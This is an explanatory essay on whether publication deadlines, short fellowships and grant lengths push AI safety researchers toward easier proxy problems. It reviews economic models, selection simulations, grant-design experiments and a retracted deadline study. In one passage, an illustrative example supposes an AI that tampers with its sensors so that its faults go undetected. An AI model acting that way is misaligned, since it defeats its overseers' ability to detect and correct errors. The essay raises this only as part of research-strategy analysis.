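# How publication deadlines, short fellowships and career clocks shape problem choice in AI safety research

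## Background on the deadlines, terms and grants, and the claim made about them

AI safety research is the technical and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Technical work includes alignment (making systems act as people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network), evaluations (testing what a model can and will do) and control (limiting the damage a model could do even if its aims are bad). The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated roughly 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy, though one commenter argued from past revisions that the count might be too low by half or more. These people work at AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, at non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR, in a few government institutes, in university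 groups mostly of three to fifteen people, and in some cases alone. The field has shifted away from universities because companies and non-profits have more money and can act faster, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

Much AI safety research has to be finished by a fixed date, such as a conference deadline or the end of a fellowship or grant. Any fixed period after which somebody judges a researcher can be called a career clock. Critics within the field argue that these clocks push researchers toward problems small enough to finish in time and away from the ones that matter most for the safety of advanced AI. Defenders reply that without fixed dates, much of the research would stay too vague to be right or wrong.

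### The four clocks

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. The conference cycle is the repeating round of submission, review and decision at the largest of them. Full papers for the 2026 meeting of ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, were due on 28 January, with no extensions. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set a deadline of 6 May, with decisions on 24 September. Submissions to ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, closed the next day, and ICLR will announce its decisions on 16 December. Abstracts for the next ICML are due on 14 January 2027. A research group submitting to all three conferences therefore faces a deadline every three to five months, and a team rejected by ICLR in December will have about four weeks to rework its paper for ICML. ICML also forbids submitting the same paper elsewhere at the same time, so each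 attempt ties up a paper for months.

A fellowship is a mentored research programme for people entering the field, and it usually lasts between ten weeks and six months. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers in Berkeley and London, runs a main term of ten to twelve weeks. The autumn 2026 term lasted ten, and MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists twelve for the term starting in January 2027. Fellows traditionally hand in a research plan midway and present their work at a symposium at the end. Some then receive a funded extension of six to twelve months, which requires a strong project and their mentor's endorsement and so depends on what they do in the main term.

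A PhD lasts much longer. Half of the people who earned US doctorates in computer and information science in 2024 had taken more than 5.7 years from the start of their doctoral programme, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*. That should be ample time for a hard problem, but a machine learning student passes about seventeen deadlines for the three big conferences in those years. The more of these deadlines the student feels bound to meet, the less the length of the PhD helps them take on such a problem.

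Grants for a single safety project mostly run from six months to three years. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), from the funder now called Coefficient Giving, expected projects to last six months to two years. In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* offered one to two years and Schmidt Sciences one to three. Grants can also set shorter deadlines within their full term. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its partners opened a fund in 2025 that paid recipients monthly in arrears, on condition that they reported against milestones. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out this arrangement, known as a milestone-based grant. The fund's first round came to over £27 million across more than 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

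### Proxy problems, stepping stones and substitutions

A proxy problem is an easier or more measurable problem that a researcher works on instead of the one they set out to solve. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether overseers could tell when a highly capable AI is deceiving them. No such AI is available to study, and there is no agreed way to check the answer. So the researcher takes a small model, instructs it to answer trivia questions falsely half the time, and trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to separate the false answers from the true ones. This is a sensible ten-week project with a measurable result, and it will probably lead to a paper.

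The trivia task helps with the original question if the researcher goes on to test whether the classifier also catches lies that nobody asked for, in settings it was never trained on, and would give up the approach if it failed there. If the researcher, and then other people, instead spend the next two years raising the score on the trivia questions, the proxy has become a substitute for the original question. A rough test is whether any result the project could plausibly produce would change what the researcher believes or does about the larger problem.

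A proxy problem can be a substitution even if it is very hard, or a stepping stone even if it takes only an afternoon, so difficulty does not distinguish the two. An outsider cannot always tell them apart from the paper either, because the first paper in a line of substitutions may be identical to the first in a line of stepping stones. Proxy problems are therefore awkward to count, and evidence that researchers choose easier problems is not yet evidence of harm.

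Many people in the field openly choose proxies. Open Philanthropy asked for better "toy models" for interpretability, which it defined as small, simplified proxies that capture some important dynamic of deep learning. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who mentors at MATS, starts with what the field still needs to achieve by the time AI reaches human level, then picks out the parts that researchers can study on today's models. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes an approach in which researchers use feedback from proxy tasks instead of trying to reverse-engineer a network completely. These proxies are all intended as stepping stones, but critics doubt that researchers will keep to that intention under the pressure of deadlines, short fellowships and career clocks.

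### The claim as a chain

The critics' claim has five links, and it is worth taking them separately because different kinds of evidence bear on each.

1. The clock is short compared with the time the problem needs. Calls for papers, fellowship terms and grant conditions give the length of the clock. The other half of the comparison is harder. Case histories show how long past problems took, but nobody knows how long an unsolved one will take.

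2. The researcher needs a legible output before the clock runs out, that is, a result outsiders can recognise and count, such as a paper, a code release or a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a score). Written rules show what conferences, programmes and funders ask for. Records of who received an extension, a grant or a job show what they reward, which may be something else.

3. Hard problems rarely yield such an output in time. Publication data can test this by comparing how long unusual and incremental papers take to appear and to win recognition. Such data have a blind spot, though, because a project that its author abandons in the tenth week leaves no paper behind.

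4. So researchers pick easier problems, or programmes and funders retain the people who had picked them already. Randomised studies come closest to showing cause here, since they vary a deadline or the length of a grant by lot. Comparisons of working scientists on long and short terms involve real careers, but the two groups may have differed from the start. Formal models can show which assumptions would produce the shift. They cannot show that those assumptions hold in AI safety.

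5. As a result the larger problem goes unworked. Testing this takes a picture of the whole field, and the available pictures have a bias of their own. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) tried to include early and hard-to-describe work, and its authors concede that they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems". A survey built from papers and posts will tend to miss the very people whose absence it would need to establish.

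The fifth link can fail even when the other four hold. If every fellow in a cohort works on something small while a few researchers with long-term funding work on the large question, the field has divided its labour, perhaps sensibly. Critics must also argue that too few people are in the second group, or that these time limits shrink it by forcing newcomers out before they can join.

The first link is also changing, because a twelve-week term now fits more work than it used to. ICLR's organisers tell experienced authors that a project like those they might have submitted five years ago may now take half the time, partly because of coding assistants, and ask them for "your slow science" instead. The time saved should help most where running experiments is the bottleneck, but it is less clear how much it helps someone who does not yet know which experiment to run.

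### Incentive effects and selection effects

The fourth link contains two mechanisms. One is an incentive effect, in which the clock changes which problem a researcher chooses. For example, a fellow who would have worked on the hard question if they had three years chooses the trivia task because they have twelve weeks. The other is a selection effect, in which the clock changes who stays funded, even if nobody changes their choice of problem.

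A made-up example shows how strong the second can be. Suppose ten fellows arrive, and five choose a hard problem and five an easy one. By the end, one fellow on the hard problem and four on the easy one have a presentable result, and the programme extends everyone with a result. The share of fellows on the hard problem falls from a half to a fifth in a single round, even though every fellow followed their own judgement and the programme reasonably rewarded visible progress.

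Incentive effects and selection effects look the same in a snapshot of the field. Telling them apart requires either following the same researchers as their time limits change, which reveals an incentive effect, or comparing the topics of those who stayed with the topics of those who left. A longer term should weaken an incentive effect fairly directly. It weakens a selection effect only if work on the hard problem starts to produce visible results within that term. Otherwise, the people judging the researchers have to change what they count.

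The alignment researcher John Wentworth's essay *The Field of AI Alignment* is a prominent statement of the complaint. He gives selection the larger role in what he calls streetlighting, which means working where progress is easy to see instead of where the answer is likely to lie. He adds that newcomers often flinch from a hard problem within seconds of seeing it. If he is right, this weakens the case against deadlines and short grants, because someone who turns away that quickly would do so even with ten years of funding.

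Other pressures could also lead safety researchers to concentrate on small problems. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of papers before release shaped which projects staff were willing to take on. A researcher who expects human-level AI within two years has a reason to prefer short projects whatever the length of the grant. Evidence that researchers concentrate on small problems is therefore not enough to show that deadlines and other time limits are the cause.

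### The opposing claim

The argument for deadlines and short terms is that they expose ideas that will never become testable after three months instead of five years. A researcher who must submit in January has to decide by then what the claim is and what would count against it. ICML requires authors to state every claim clearly and support it with reproducible experiments or sound theoretical analysis. UK AISI asked applicants for defined objectives and tangible outputs, but also for work that went beyond incremental improvement. One reviewer of Wentworth's essay wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability.

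Defenders of short terms and deadlines can accept most of the argument, including that researchers need something to show and narrow their problems to fit the time they have. The disagreement is over what the field loses as a result. It loses something if the researcher would otherwise have made slow progress on the large question, but very little if the alternative was two years of notes that nobody could check.

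### Where the work appears, and whom the clocks miss

Much AI safety research never appears at a conference, or appears there only after its audience has read it. Researchers post papers before peer review on preprint servers, chiefly arXiv, and both ICML and ICLR permit this. Others publish first on LessWrong, a community discussion site, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Many find conferences too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, objects to the wait after submission. He told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years anywhere else.

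Conference deadlines constrain some researchers more than others. A salaried researcher at a non-profit can post a result whenever it is ready and may never submit it anywhere. A doctoral student who wants an academic post has less freedom, because universities give informal venues little credit. *An alignment journal*, which announces a planned peer-reviewed outlet, notes that workshops do not provide formal publications for career progression. It adds that online forums are extremely quick but give uneven feedback, often without deep expert review except for the most popular work. The planned journal promises rapid review for foundational research, which its organisers think existing venues serve badly.

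Researchers who leave the conference cycle still face the other three clocks. A fellow who posts to the Alignment Forum still presents at the end of the term, and an independent researcher on a one-year grant still has to apply for the next one. Tenured academics and permanent staff at companies and well-funded non-profits probably have the fewest fixed dates. If clocks drive the choice of problem, these groups should take on larger and less tidy problems than fellows and students do, even after allowing for their greater experience and resources.

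## What formal models say about short evaluation periods

Suppose a proxy problem reliably yields one unit of useful knowledge per term. A hard problem yields nothing until the end of the fourth term, when it has a 30% chance of yielding 20 units. Over four terms, the hard problem yields 6 units on average and the proxy yields 4. But a reviewer who compares them after one, two or three terms will find that the proxy is ahead, because the hard problem has yielded nothing yet. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI safety.

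Even with a review period of four terms, seven in ten of the people on the hard problem would have no results, so a researcher who needs some output to stay employed might still choose the proxy. If the chance of success were below 0.2, the proxy would be the better choice however long the review period. How much a longer period helps therefore depends on the chance of success and on what sponsors reward.

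### Manso's model of exploration and exploitation

The economist Gustavo Manso wrote *Motivating Innovation* (2011) about managers and firms, but its model fits research quite well. A sponsor hires a worker for two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. In each period the worker can use a known method, try a new one whose chance of success is uncertain, or idle. Exploitation means using the known method twice. Exploration means trying the new method first, keeping it if it works and going back to the known method if it fails. The sponsor sees the successes and failures but not what the worker did.

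In Manso's illustrative numbers, the known method succeeds 50% of the time, and even an idle worker succeeds 25% of the time. The new method's estimated chance of success is 30% at first. One success would raise that estimate to 70%, and one failure would lower it to about 13%.

With these numbers, a worker who simply wants as many successes as possible does better to exploit if there are only two periods. Exploitation gives an average of 1.0 successes over the two periods. Exploration gives 0.3 in the first period and 0.56 in the second (0.3 × 0.7 plus 0.7 × 0.5), for a total of 0.86. But if the worker sticks with whichever method looked better after the first trial, exploration keeps giving 0.56 against 0.5 in every later period and pulls ahead in the fifth, by 2.54 successes to 2.50. A short horizon thus makes exploration less worthwhile even for someone with no worries about pay. Manso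 adds that a team should explore more than a lone worker would, because every member can use what one finds.

The sponsor's problem is to get the worker to explore when only results are visible. Manso derives the cheapest payments that would do it. With the numbers already given, and an effort cost of 1 per period for either method, the formulas give these totals:

| Result in period 1, then period 2 | Pay that secures exploitation | Pay that secures exploration |
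|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 8 | 13.3 |
| Success, failure | 4 | 0 |
| Failure, success | 4 | 4.7 |
| Failure, failure | 0 | 0.7 |

To encourage exploitation, the sponsor pays 4 per success, whenever it comes. To encourage exploration, the sponsor pays more for two failures than for a success followed by a failure. An early success is more likely with the known method (0.5 against 0.3), so a bonus for it would draw the worker back to that method. The sponsor does better to reserve the large payment for two successes, because a worker who has found a better method will probably succeed again.

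The sponsor makes a small payment for early failure because an explorer fails in the first period 70% of the time and an exploiter 50%, so an early failure is some evidence that the worker explored. Two successes are weaker evidence of exploration, since the explorer achieves them 21% of the time and the exploiter 25%. But an idler fails most often, so the sponsor has to combine the payment for failure with a large late reward. Where the new method is more likely to succeed, the payment for failure disappears, and the sponsor relies on the late reward.

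In the case closest to a ten-week fellowship, Manso's sponsor can promise nothing beyond the current period. A series of one-period contracts then motivates exploitation as well as a long contract does, but motivating exploration costs more and may be impossible. If the sponsor rewards success this period, the worker uses the known method, and if the sponsor rewards failure, the worker idles. With Manso's numbers, one-period contracts can motivate exploration only if the new method takes less than about 28% of the effort of the known one. A programme that grants extensions based only on the current term's output is in much the same position. It could avoid this problem by building a reputation for backing people after honest failures, because Manso counts such a reputation as a form of long-term commitment.

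The threat of dismissal after an early failure discourages idling, but it also discourages exploration. When the new method is costly to try, the sponsor does best to keep people on even when dismissing them would save money at that point. Manso gives academic tenure as an example.

Frequent review is compatible with exploration. In the model, exploration requires feedback after the first period, because the worker has to know whether to keep the new method. Tying rewards to the early result is what discourages exploration. A fellow who presents a failed approach in week five and gets advice can still explore, but has a reason not to if funding depends on that presentation.

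In Manso's model, the sponsor has already decided that exploration is worthwhile and knows the odds of success. No funder of AI safety research knows those odds. The model also allows only two outcomes, success and failure. If the new method could produce a conspicuous early breakthrough, the sponsor might reward that directly. Manso and two colleagues later looked for the predicted pattern among biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute.

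### Why sponsors ask for output at all

A grant is an upfront payment without enforceable goals, as Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) point out in *Designing Scientific Grants*, and the funder often cannot see how the recipient uses it. It is hard for funders to stop asking for early results because judging people on what they have produced is one of the few ways to reward work they cannot observe.

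*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) models a drawback of that remedy. In the model, a researcher chooses both how hard to work and how risky a project to take on. A project with no publishable result may mean that the researcher took a bold risk or that they did very little. To make hard work worthwhile, the scientific community has to give greater rewards to researchers who publish than to those who do not, which also penalises risk. In one numerical example, the reward scheme that scientists would choose for themselves produces 0.203 units of scientific value per person, out of a possible 0.25. Steeper prizes for major discoveries would close the gap, but they would leave the scientists worse off because more of them would end up with little to show for their work.

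The distortion disappears if the people who give rewards can observe effort, even if they cannot observe risk. A mentor who meets a fellow every week can tell whether the fellow tried something ambitious and failed or did little work, but a hiring committee reading the fellow's CV a year later usually cannot. A short fellowship could therefore, in principle, protect work on hard problems better than a long post under distant evaluators, provided that the mentor's judgement counts for more than the fellow's output.

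### Selection without any change of mind

The worker in Manso's model and the researchers in Gross and Bergstrom's respond to incentives, but nobody needs to in the selection model that John Wentworth set out in *The Field of AI Alignment* in December 2024. Two new researchers, Alice and Bob, enter the field through a fellowship or a short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she has no way to make progress on it, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. He gets some toy but tangible results, feels that he is making progress and carries on, and funders keep paying him.

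Wentworth concedes that on this model the easy problems may be the right ones to work on. Funders reward Bob for having results, whether or not the results matter. Wentworth's case that the resulting drift toward tractable problems does harm rests on separate arguments about which problems are the real bottlenecks. Critics who defend choosing problems by tractability reject those arguments.

A hypothetical example illustrates how fast the drift could be. In a field with 80 researchers on proxies and 20 on hard problems, funders renew only those with output, so the chance of renewal per round is 0.8 for the proxy group and 0.15 for the hard-problem group. After two rounds, on average, about 51 people remain on proxies and 0.45 on hard problems. The hard-problem group has shrunk from 20% of the field to under 1%, although nobody has switched problems. If funders could recognise good partial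 work and renewed the hard-problem group at 0.6, about 7 of its members would remain, or 12% of the field. Each round multiplies the ratio of hard-problem to proxy researchers by the ratio of their renewal rates, so the loss compounds with every review.

The example leaves out recruitment. If newcomers fill every vacancy among the 100 places and a fifth of newcomers choose hard problems, the hard group settles at between five and six people instead of vanishing. About 85% of the group are newcomers at any time, so the field has hardly anyone with experience of hard problems.

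Wentworth's "flinching away" model accounts for the rest of the pattern. In it, a third newcomer, Carol, takes up the same problem as Alice. She notices that an AI able to tamper with its sensors could make faults undetectable, so that trial and error would no longer work. She briefly considers whether one could do without reliable sensors, but when she sees no starting point within a few seconds, she goes back to something easier. She then justifies the choice, for example by saying that the easier version makes useful marginal progress or that future AI systems will solve the rest. Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, because in his experience they can see ways to start on problems where others see none.

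The evidence for this model is mostly Wentworth's own observation, and one reviewer of the essay dismissed it as armchair psychologising. The model is also hard to test as he states it, because he holds that a person who has flinched will always find some rationalisation. No reason Carol gives for preferring the easier problem could therefore count against the model. The selection model is easier to test, since anyone with a programme's records could compare renewal rates by type of problem.

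### Selection for careless work and selection for risk

*The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) had already simulated selection of this kind. In its model, 100 laboratories test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true, and publish their new positive findings. Each lab puts some level of effort into avoiding false positives, and labs that put in more effort complete fewer studies. At the end of each round, an old lab closes and a lab with a high publication score founds a new one, which copies the founder's methods with small random changes. No lab cheats or adjusts its methods on purpose.

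Effort still fell in the model because labs that put in less effort published more. By the model's formulas, a lab at the lowest level of effort publishes almost nine times as many new findings as a lab at the starting level, but about 88% of its findings are false, compared with 36% of the other lab's. Replication slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it, even when half of all studies were replications and a failed replication made the original lab lose 100 times what it had gained from the finding. Some careless labs avoided detection by luck, and the luckiest of them scored higher than every careful lab.

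Smaldino and McElreath's simulation is about poor methods, not easy problems. Only in their discussion do they suggest that people who need years for a difficult question may lose out to those who publish shallower work more often. For AI safety, their result raises the further worry that selection on output could also lower the quality of work on proxies.

*The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019), by the philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor, adapts the simulation and reaches a conclusion that seems to contradict Wentworth's. Its cautious labs succeed 80% of the time and earn 1 unit of credit per success. Its risky labs succeed less often, and some never do, but they earn more when they succeed. When a risky success earned 10 units, the average risky lab earned about 0.5 units per round and the average cautious lab 0.8, yet the two types took over the population equally often.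 This happened because only the best lab in a random sample of ten could found a new one, and the best labs were mostly risk-takers whose projects had succeeded; stiffer competition favoured risk even more.

Much of the conflict between Wentworth's and O'Connor's conclusions comes from their different renewal rules. Wentworth's funders renew anyone who produces tangible output, so they favour the reliable proxy. O'Connor's labs compete for a few places on accumulated credit, so one large success outweighs many small ones, and they can wait years for it. She notes that her model leaves out the pressure on young researchers to publish within a short period to get a job, which might favour dependable projects.

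The risky labs in her model also did worse when they could not pass their success on. If a risky lab's student had to find a new idea, with a new chance of working, cautious labs tended to dominate at moderate payoffs. A newcomer can learn to build benchmarks from someone who builds them well, but it is less clear that anyone can learn to make a second breakthrough on a problem with no established method.

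### The case for stopping early

Alice's story can also be an argument for short terms. She learned within months that she had no workable approach to the problem, and then moved to work she could do. With a five-year grant, she might have taken five years to learn this.

The opening example gives a rough value for this. Suppose a review after one term could perfectly predict which attempts at the hard problem would fail, and the people on those attempts spent the other three terms on the proxy. The average value of starting on the hard problem would rise from 6 units to 8.1. The chance of success needed to make starting on the hard problem better than working on the proxy throughout would fall from one in five to about one in seventeen.

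Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017), in *Innovation Policies*, make a related argument about investors. An investor who promises to tolerate early failure will ask for a larger share of the company, and the more radical the project, the larger the share. For the most radical projects the required share is too large, so only investors who are prepared to pull out early can fund them. If every investor competes for founders by promising tolerance, the most radical projects may get no funding. Research funders do not take shares, so the mechanism does not apply exactly. But their budgets are limited, so extending a failing project leaves less money for other long shots.

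Large upfront grants involve a similar trade-off. In *Financing Risk and Innovation* (2014), Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf show that giving a venture more money at the start protects it if later funding becomes unavailable, but reduces the value of being able to stop funding it.

These results conflict with Manso's less than they seem to. Manso's explorer also drops the new method as soon as it fails, but stays employed and works on something else in the second period. Whether to stop a project early is a separate decision from how to treat the person who tried it. In Manso's model, the harm comes from paying for early success and promising nothing beyond the current period. The threat of dismissal adds to that harm only when the new method takes a lot of effort to try. A fellowship that ended unpromising projects in week five but extended the fellows' terms would get much of the benefit of both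 arguments.

### Which assumptions decide the result

The value of an early review depends mostly on how well it can tell promising projects from doomed ones, and a real reviewer will stop some of both. In the opening example, stopping a promising project loses 17 units on average, stopping a doomed one gains 3, and there are 7 doomed projects for every 3 promising ones. The review therefore helps only if it is at least 2.4 times as likely to stop a doomed project as a promising one. A reviewer who goes by output alone stops both kinds after one term, because neither has produced any by then. The average value then falls to 3 units, less than the proxy would have given from the start. Early stopping is therefore a good policy only where an expert can see partial progress. In AI safety this probably varies from problem to problem. An experiment on a current model can fail clearly within weeks,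 whereas experts often disagree for years about whether a line of theoretical work is making progress.

The conclusions also depend on the value of the hard problem, which is an assumption in these models. Two people who put its chance of yielding 20 units at 0.3 and 0.03 will draw opposite conclusions about the same ten-week term, and neither has data to support their estimate.

All the worked examples also assume that a researcher does one thing at a time. Gross and Bergstrom make the same simplification and note that real researchers can work on a mix of safe and risky projects. Suppose a researcher working on the hard problem spends a quarter of each term on a proxy, and that a quarter of a unit is enough to satisfy the reviewer. The hard problem then takes five and a third terms instead of four. Short reviews delay the work by a third but do not make the researcher abandon it, as long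 as the proxy stays small and the hard problem can be done with interruptions.

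## Randomised studies of grant length and deadlines

Manso's model predicts that people take more risks when they can count on longer support. The most direct test would be to award real grants of different lengths at random and see what the recipients work on. Myers and Tham (*Money, Time, and Grant Design*, 2023) judged this far too expensive, because the median grant at the American universities they studied was $300,000 over three years, so they randomised hypothetical grants instead.

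### Hypothetical grants of two to ten years

Myers and Tham emailed about 130,000 professors at roughly 150 of the US universities with the largest research budgets. Only 3.3% completed the survey, though their publication and grant records were similar to everyone else's. The final sample was 4,175 professors in fields from engineering to the humanities, 59% of them with tenure. Each imagined suddenly receiving a grant of randomly assigned size ($100,000 to $2 million) and length (two to ten years) to spend on any research they liked. The professors then picked, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

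Nobody had applied for these grants, so the comparison separates the incentive effect of a grant's length from any selection effect, such as cautious people seeking one kind of grant and bold people another. The table shows the percentage-point change in each answer when the grant doubled in length or size, calculated from Myers and Tham's regression estimates.

| Change in research plans | Share choosing it | Effect of doubling the length | Effect of doubling the amount |
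|---|---|---|---|
| Increase speed | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Increase the size of ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Increase accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

After allowing for the number of tests, only three of these ten effects are clearly distinguishable from chance: the two on speed, and the effect of larger amounts on the size of ongoing projects. Shorter grants seem to make professors hurry a little, but that doesn't mean they choose easier problems. Grant length had no clear average effect on plans to take risks or move in new directions.

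Realistic changes to grants would have even smaller effects. In 2015 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) introduced a grant that was about 30% longer than its standard one and about 15% smaller. By Myers and Tham's estimates, a change of that size would shift the chance of choosing any one of the five answers by about one percentage point.

The average effect on risk-taking combines different responses from professors with and without tenure. Myers and Tham used machine-learning methods to search for groups that responded differently, and tenure was the best predictor of how a longer grant affected willingness to take risks. In one version of the analysis, doubling the grant length raised the share of tenured professors choosing riskier projects by about 3 percentage points and lowered the share among untenured professors by almost 4. The gap appeared under both methods they tried.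 Job security itself may not explain it, because only the grants were randomised, and tenured professors also tend to have more resources and a reputation to fall back on.

With an average grant, 59% of tenured professors and 47% of untenured professors chose riskier projects. No combination of grant size and length in the survey would have raised the untenured share above an estimated 52%. Tenure was therefore associated with a larger difference in willingness to take risks than any of these grants could make for an untenured professor.

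### What this means for researchers without secure jobs

Myers and Tham suggest that longer grants may matter little to professors without tenure because decisions about their jobs come too soon. Those on the tenure track were on average about two and a half years from their tenure decision, and contracts off the tenure track also averaged about two and a half years. A professor who may lose the post in year three has little use for funding in years six to ten.

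Most AI safety fellows and independent researchers have even less security. If the explanation is right, a longer grant will not make them bolder while they are still judged early in some other way. For example, a fellow with a one-year grant who has to apply for jobs after four months effectively has a four-month deadline.

Grants paid about 16% of the average salary among the professors Myers and Tham surveyed, whereas an independent safety researcher may live entirely on one. Three years of funding would give that researcher three years of employment, which is closer to temporary tenure than to a longer grant for a professor. The survey also covered no grants shorter than two years. Going from two years to four may change little if most projects fit into either, while going from twelve weeks to a year could make room for projects that would otherwise be impossible. The results are therefore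 a better guide to whether a funder should offer three years or five than to the effects of a ten-week fellowship.

Myers and Tham also asked professors how much grant money they would give up for more time. Each respondent compared a shorter grant of a stated size with a longer one and named the amount that would make the two equally attractive. The longer grant lasted 4.5 more years on average, and respondents would accept about $175,000 less for it ($607,000 instead of $782,000). In the main estimate, an extra year was worth about $57,000, or 7% of the grant. Respondents valued a 1% increase in money more than three times as much as a 1% increase in length. But the extra year only gave them longer to spend the same sum. Fellowship extensions usually come with funding, so fellows could reasonably value them much more.

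Professors who were more cautious or found it harder to raise funds would give up the most money for time. The most risk-averse third would pay about $63,000 for an extra year, against $52,000 for the least risk-averse third. A funder who offers longer but smaller grants to encourage bolder work may therefore attract more cautious applicants. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design probably matters more by changing who applies than by changing what recipients do. Their survey did not test Wentworth's selection model, which concerns who gets renewed rather than who applies.

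### Choosing between safe and risky projects

Career clocks also depend on which proposals reviewers are willing to back. In two experiments, overlapping teams used disagreement among reviewers as a proxy for risk, reasoning that a radical project may look excellent to some experts and hopeless to others.

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, recruited 313 biomedical scientists who had held NIH grants. The scientists saw real project abstracts paired with randomly assigned sets of 30 reviewer scores, and ranked four projects at a time. The average score, which is the main basis for NIH's own rankings, mattered most to them. An increase of one standard deviation made them 18 percentage points more likely to choose a project, from a base of 33%. Among projects with the same average, they mildly preferred those on which reviewers disagreed more, with one standard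 deviation more disagreement adding 1.8 percentage points. This preference was stronger for proposals close to a scientist's own research and almost disappeared for proposals far from it.

A separate group of 250 scientists chose four projects out of ten and then had to drop one. They tended to drop a project that reviewers had disagreed about more than the ones they kept. When they could instead fund a fifth project, they showed no preference for projects that reviewers disagreed about. A budget cut may therefore harm such projects, and a later increase may not undo the harm.

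*The Risk of Caution* (Carson, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pay could make people choose riskier projects. The 191 participants were master's students in business and finance, each playing the head of a company's research division. Each project's payoff was drawn at random around its average reviewer score, with a wider spread if reviewers disagreed more. The top tenth of students in a session won $100, the rest of the top quarter won $25, and everyone else received only the $15 fee for taking part. There was no penalty for bad results, so of two projects with the same average score, the one reviewers disagreed about more gave a better chance of a prize.

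The students nevertheless chose the safer of two such projects 75% of the time. They became more cautious when shown the variance of the scores, although this should have made the better choice easier to spot. In another task, they assembled portfolios of projects, and those with smaller budgets were about twice as reluctant to take on variance.

These students had no careers at stake and no review ahead of them, and their pay favoured taking risks, so a career clock does not explain their caution. Safety researchers may have the same habit, and if so, longer grants alone will not remove it. Yet the quarter of students who took the most risk were three times as likely to win a prize as the quarter who took the least. A programme that kept only the winners would therefore end up with more risk-takers, even though the prizes had persuaded few people to take risks. O'Connor found the same selection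 effect in simulated laboratories.

The scientists mildly favoured disagreement, while the students avoided it. The groups differed in too many ways for the comparison to show why, but expertise is a plausible reason because the scientists' preference was strongest close to their field. Neither experiment varied grant length, and no participant chose a project to carry out themselves.

### The retracted study of deadlines

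*Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002) was the best-known experimental evidence that deadlines improve work. *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on 2 September 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*, 2026). Its results no longer count as evidence, but readers are likely to come across them because the paper is widely cited.

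The paper reported two main studies. In one, 99 professionals in two sections of an executive course at MIT wrote three short papers. One section had to meet evenly spaced due dates and supposedly earned better grades than the other, which chose its own. In the other study, 60 students proofread three ten-page documents, each containing 100 errors. Twenty had one document due each week, twenty chose their own deadlines within three weeks, and twenty had everything due on the last day. Students with weekly deadlines reportedly made an average of 136.1 corrections, compared with 71.1 for those with a single final deadline.

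In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026) concluded that someone had tampered with or fabricated the proofreading data. Of the 20 people with a single final deadline, 18 had the same score on all three documents as another member of the group. People who did well on one document were barely more likely to do well on the next. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (2026), by the same team, found that 13 of the 49 final course grades in the section that chose its own dates broke the formula that fitted all the others, and that 12 of the 13 changes favoured the original paper's hypothesis. Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, accepts that the results are false. Ariely has said that the data cannot be trusted and that he is not sure how this happened.

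An independent replication of the proofreading study had already failed to reproduce its results. Hyndman and Bisin (2026), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”*, recruited adults enrolled at a large American public university and found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on all three measures of performance. Burger, Charness and Lynham (2010), in *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower*, had found something similar for a lengthy task, where regular deadlines neither reduced procrastination nor increased completion.

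Some participants in the replication still chose costly deadlines for themselves. Wertenbroch notes that other research supports people's demand for such commitments well, even though his paper's evidence that they improve performance no longer stands. People can want a deadline that does not improve their performance, which is a reason to give less weight to researchers who say they welcome deadlines, though they may be right about their own work.

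### How far proofreading and coursework resemble research

Everyone in the proofreading experiment had the same three weeks, but their deadlines were spaced differently. The experiment therefore tested whether deadlines prevent procrastination, and could not show what happens when people have too little time. Participants also could not swap a hard document for an easier one, which is the kind of substitution that worries critics of short fellowships.

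A proofreader also knows that the text contains errors and that another hour of reading will probably find more. A researcher on an open problem may not know whether it has a solution or what progress would look like. Coursework is somewhat closer to research because students have to develop an argument, but teachers set assignments that students can finish within the term.

The failed replication removes a popular reason for expecting evenly spaced milestones to make people work better, though milestones may still help funders stop failing projects early. It does not weaken the argument that deadlines make vague research testable, because the proofreaders had no vague idea to test.

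### What a trial in AI safety would need

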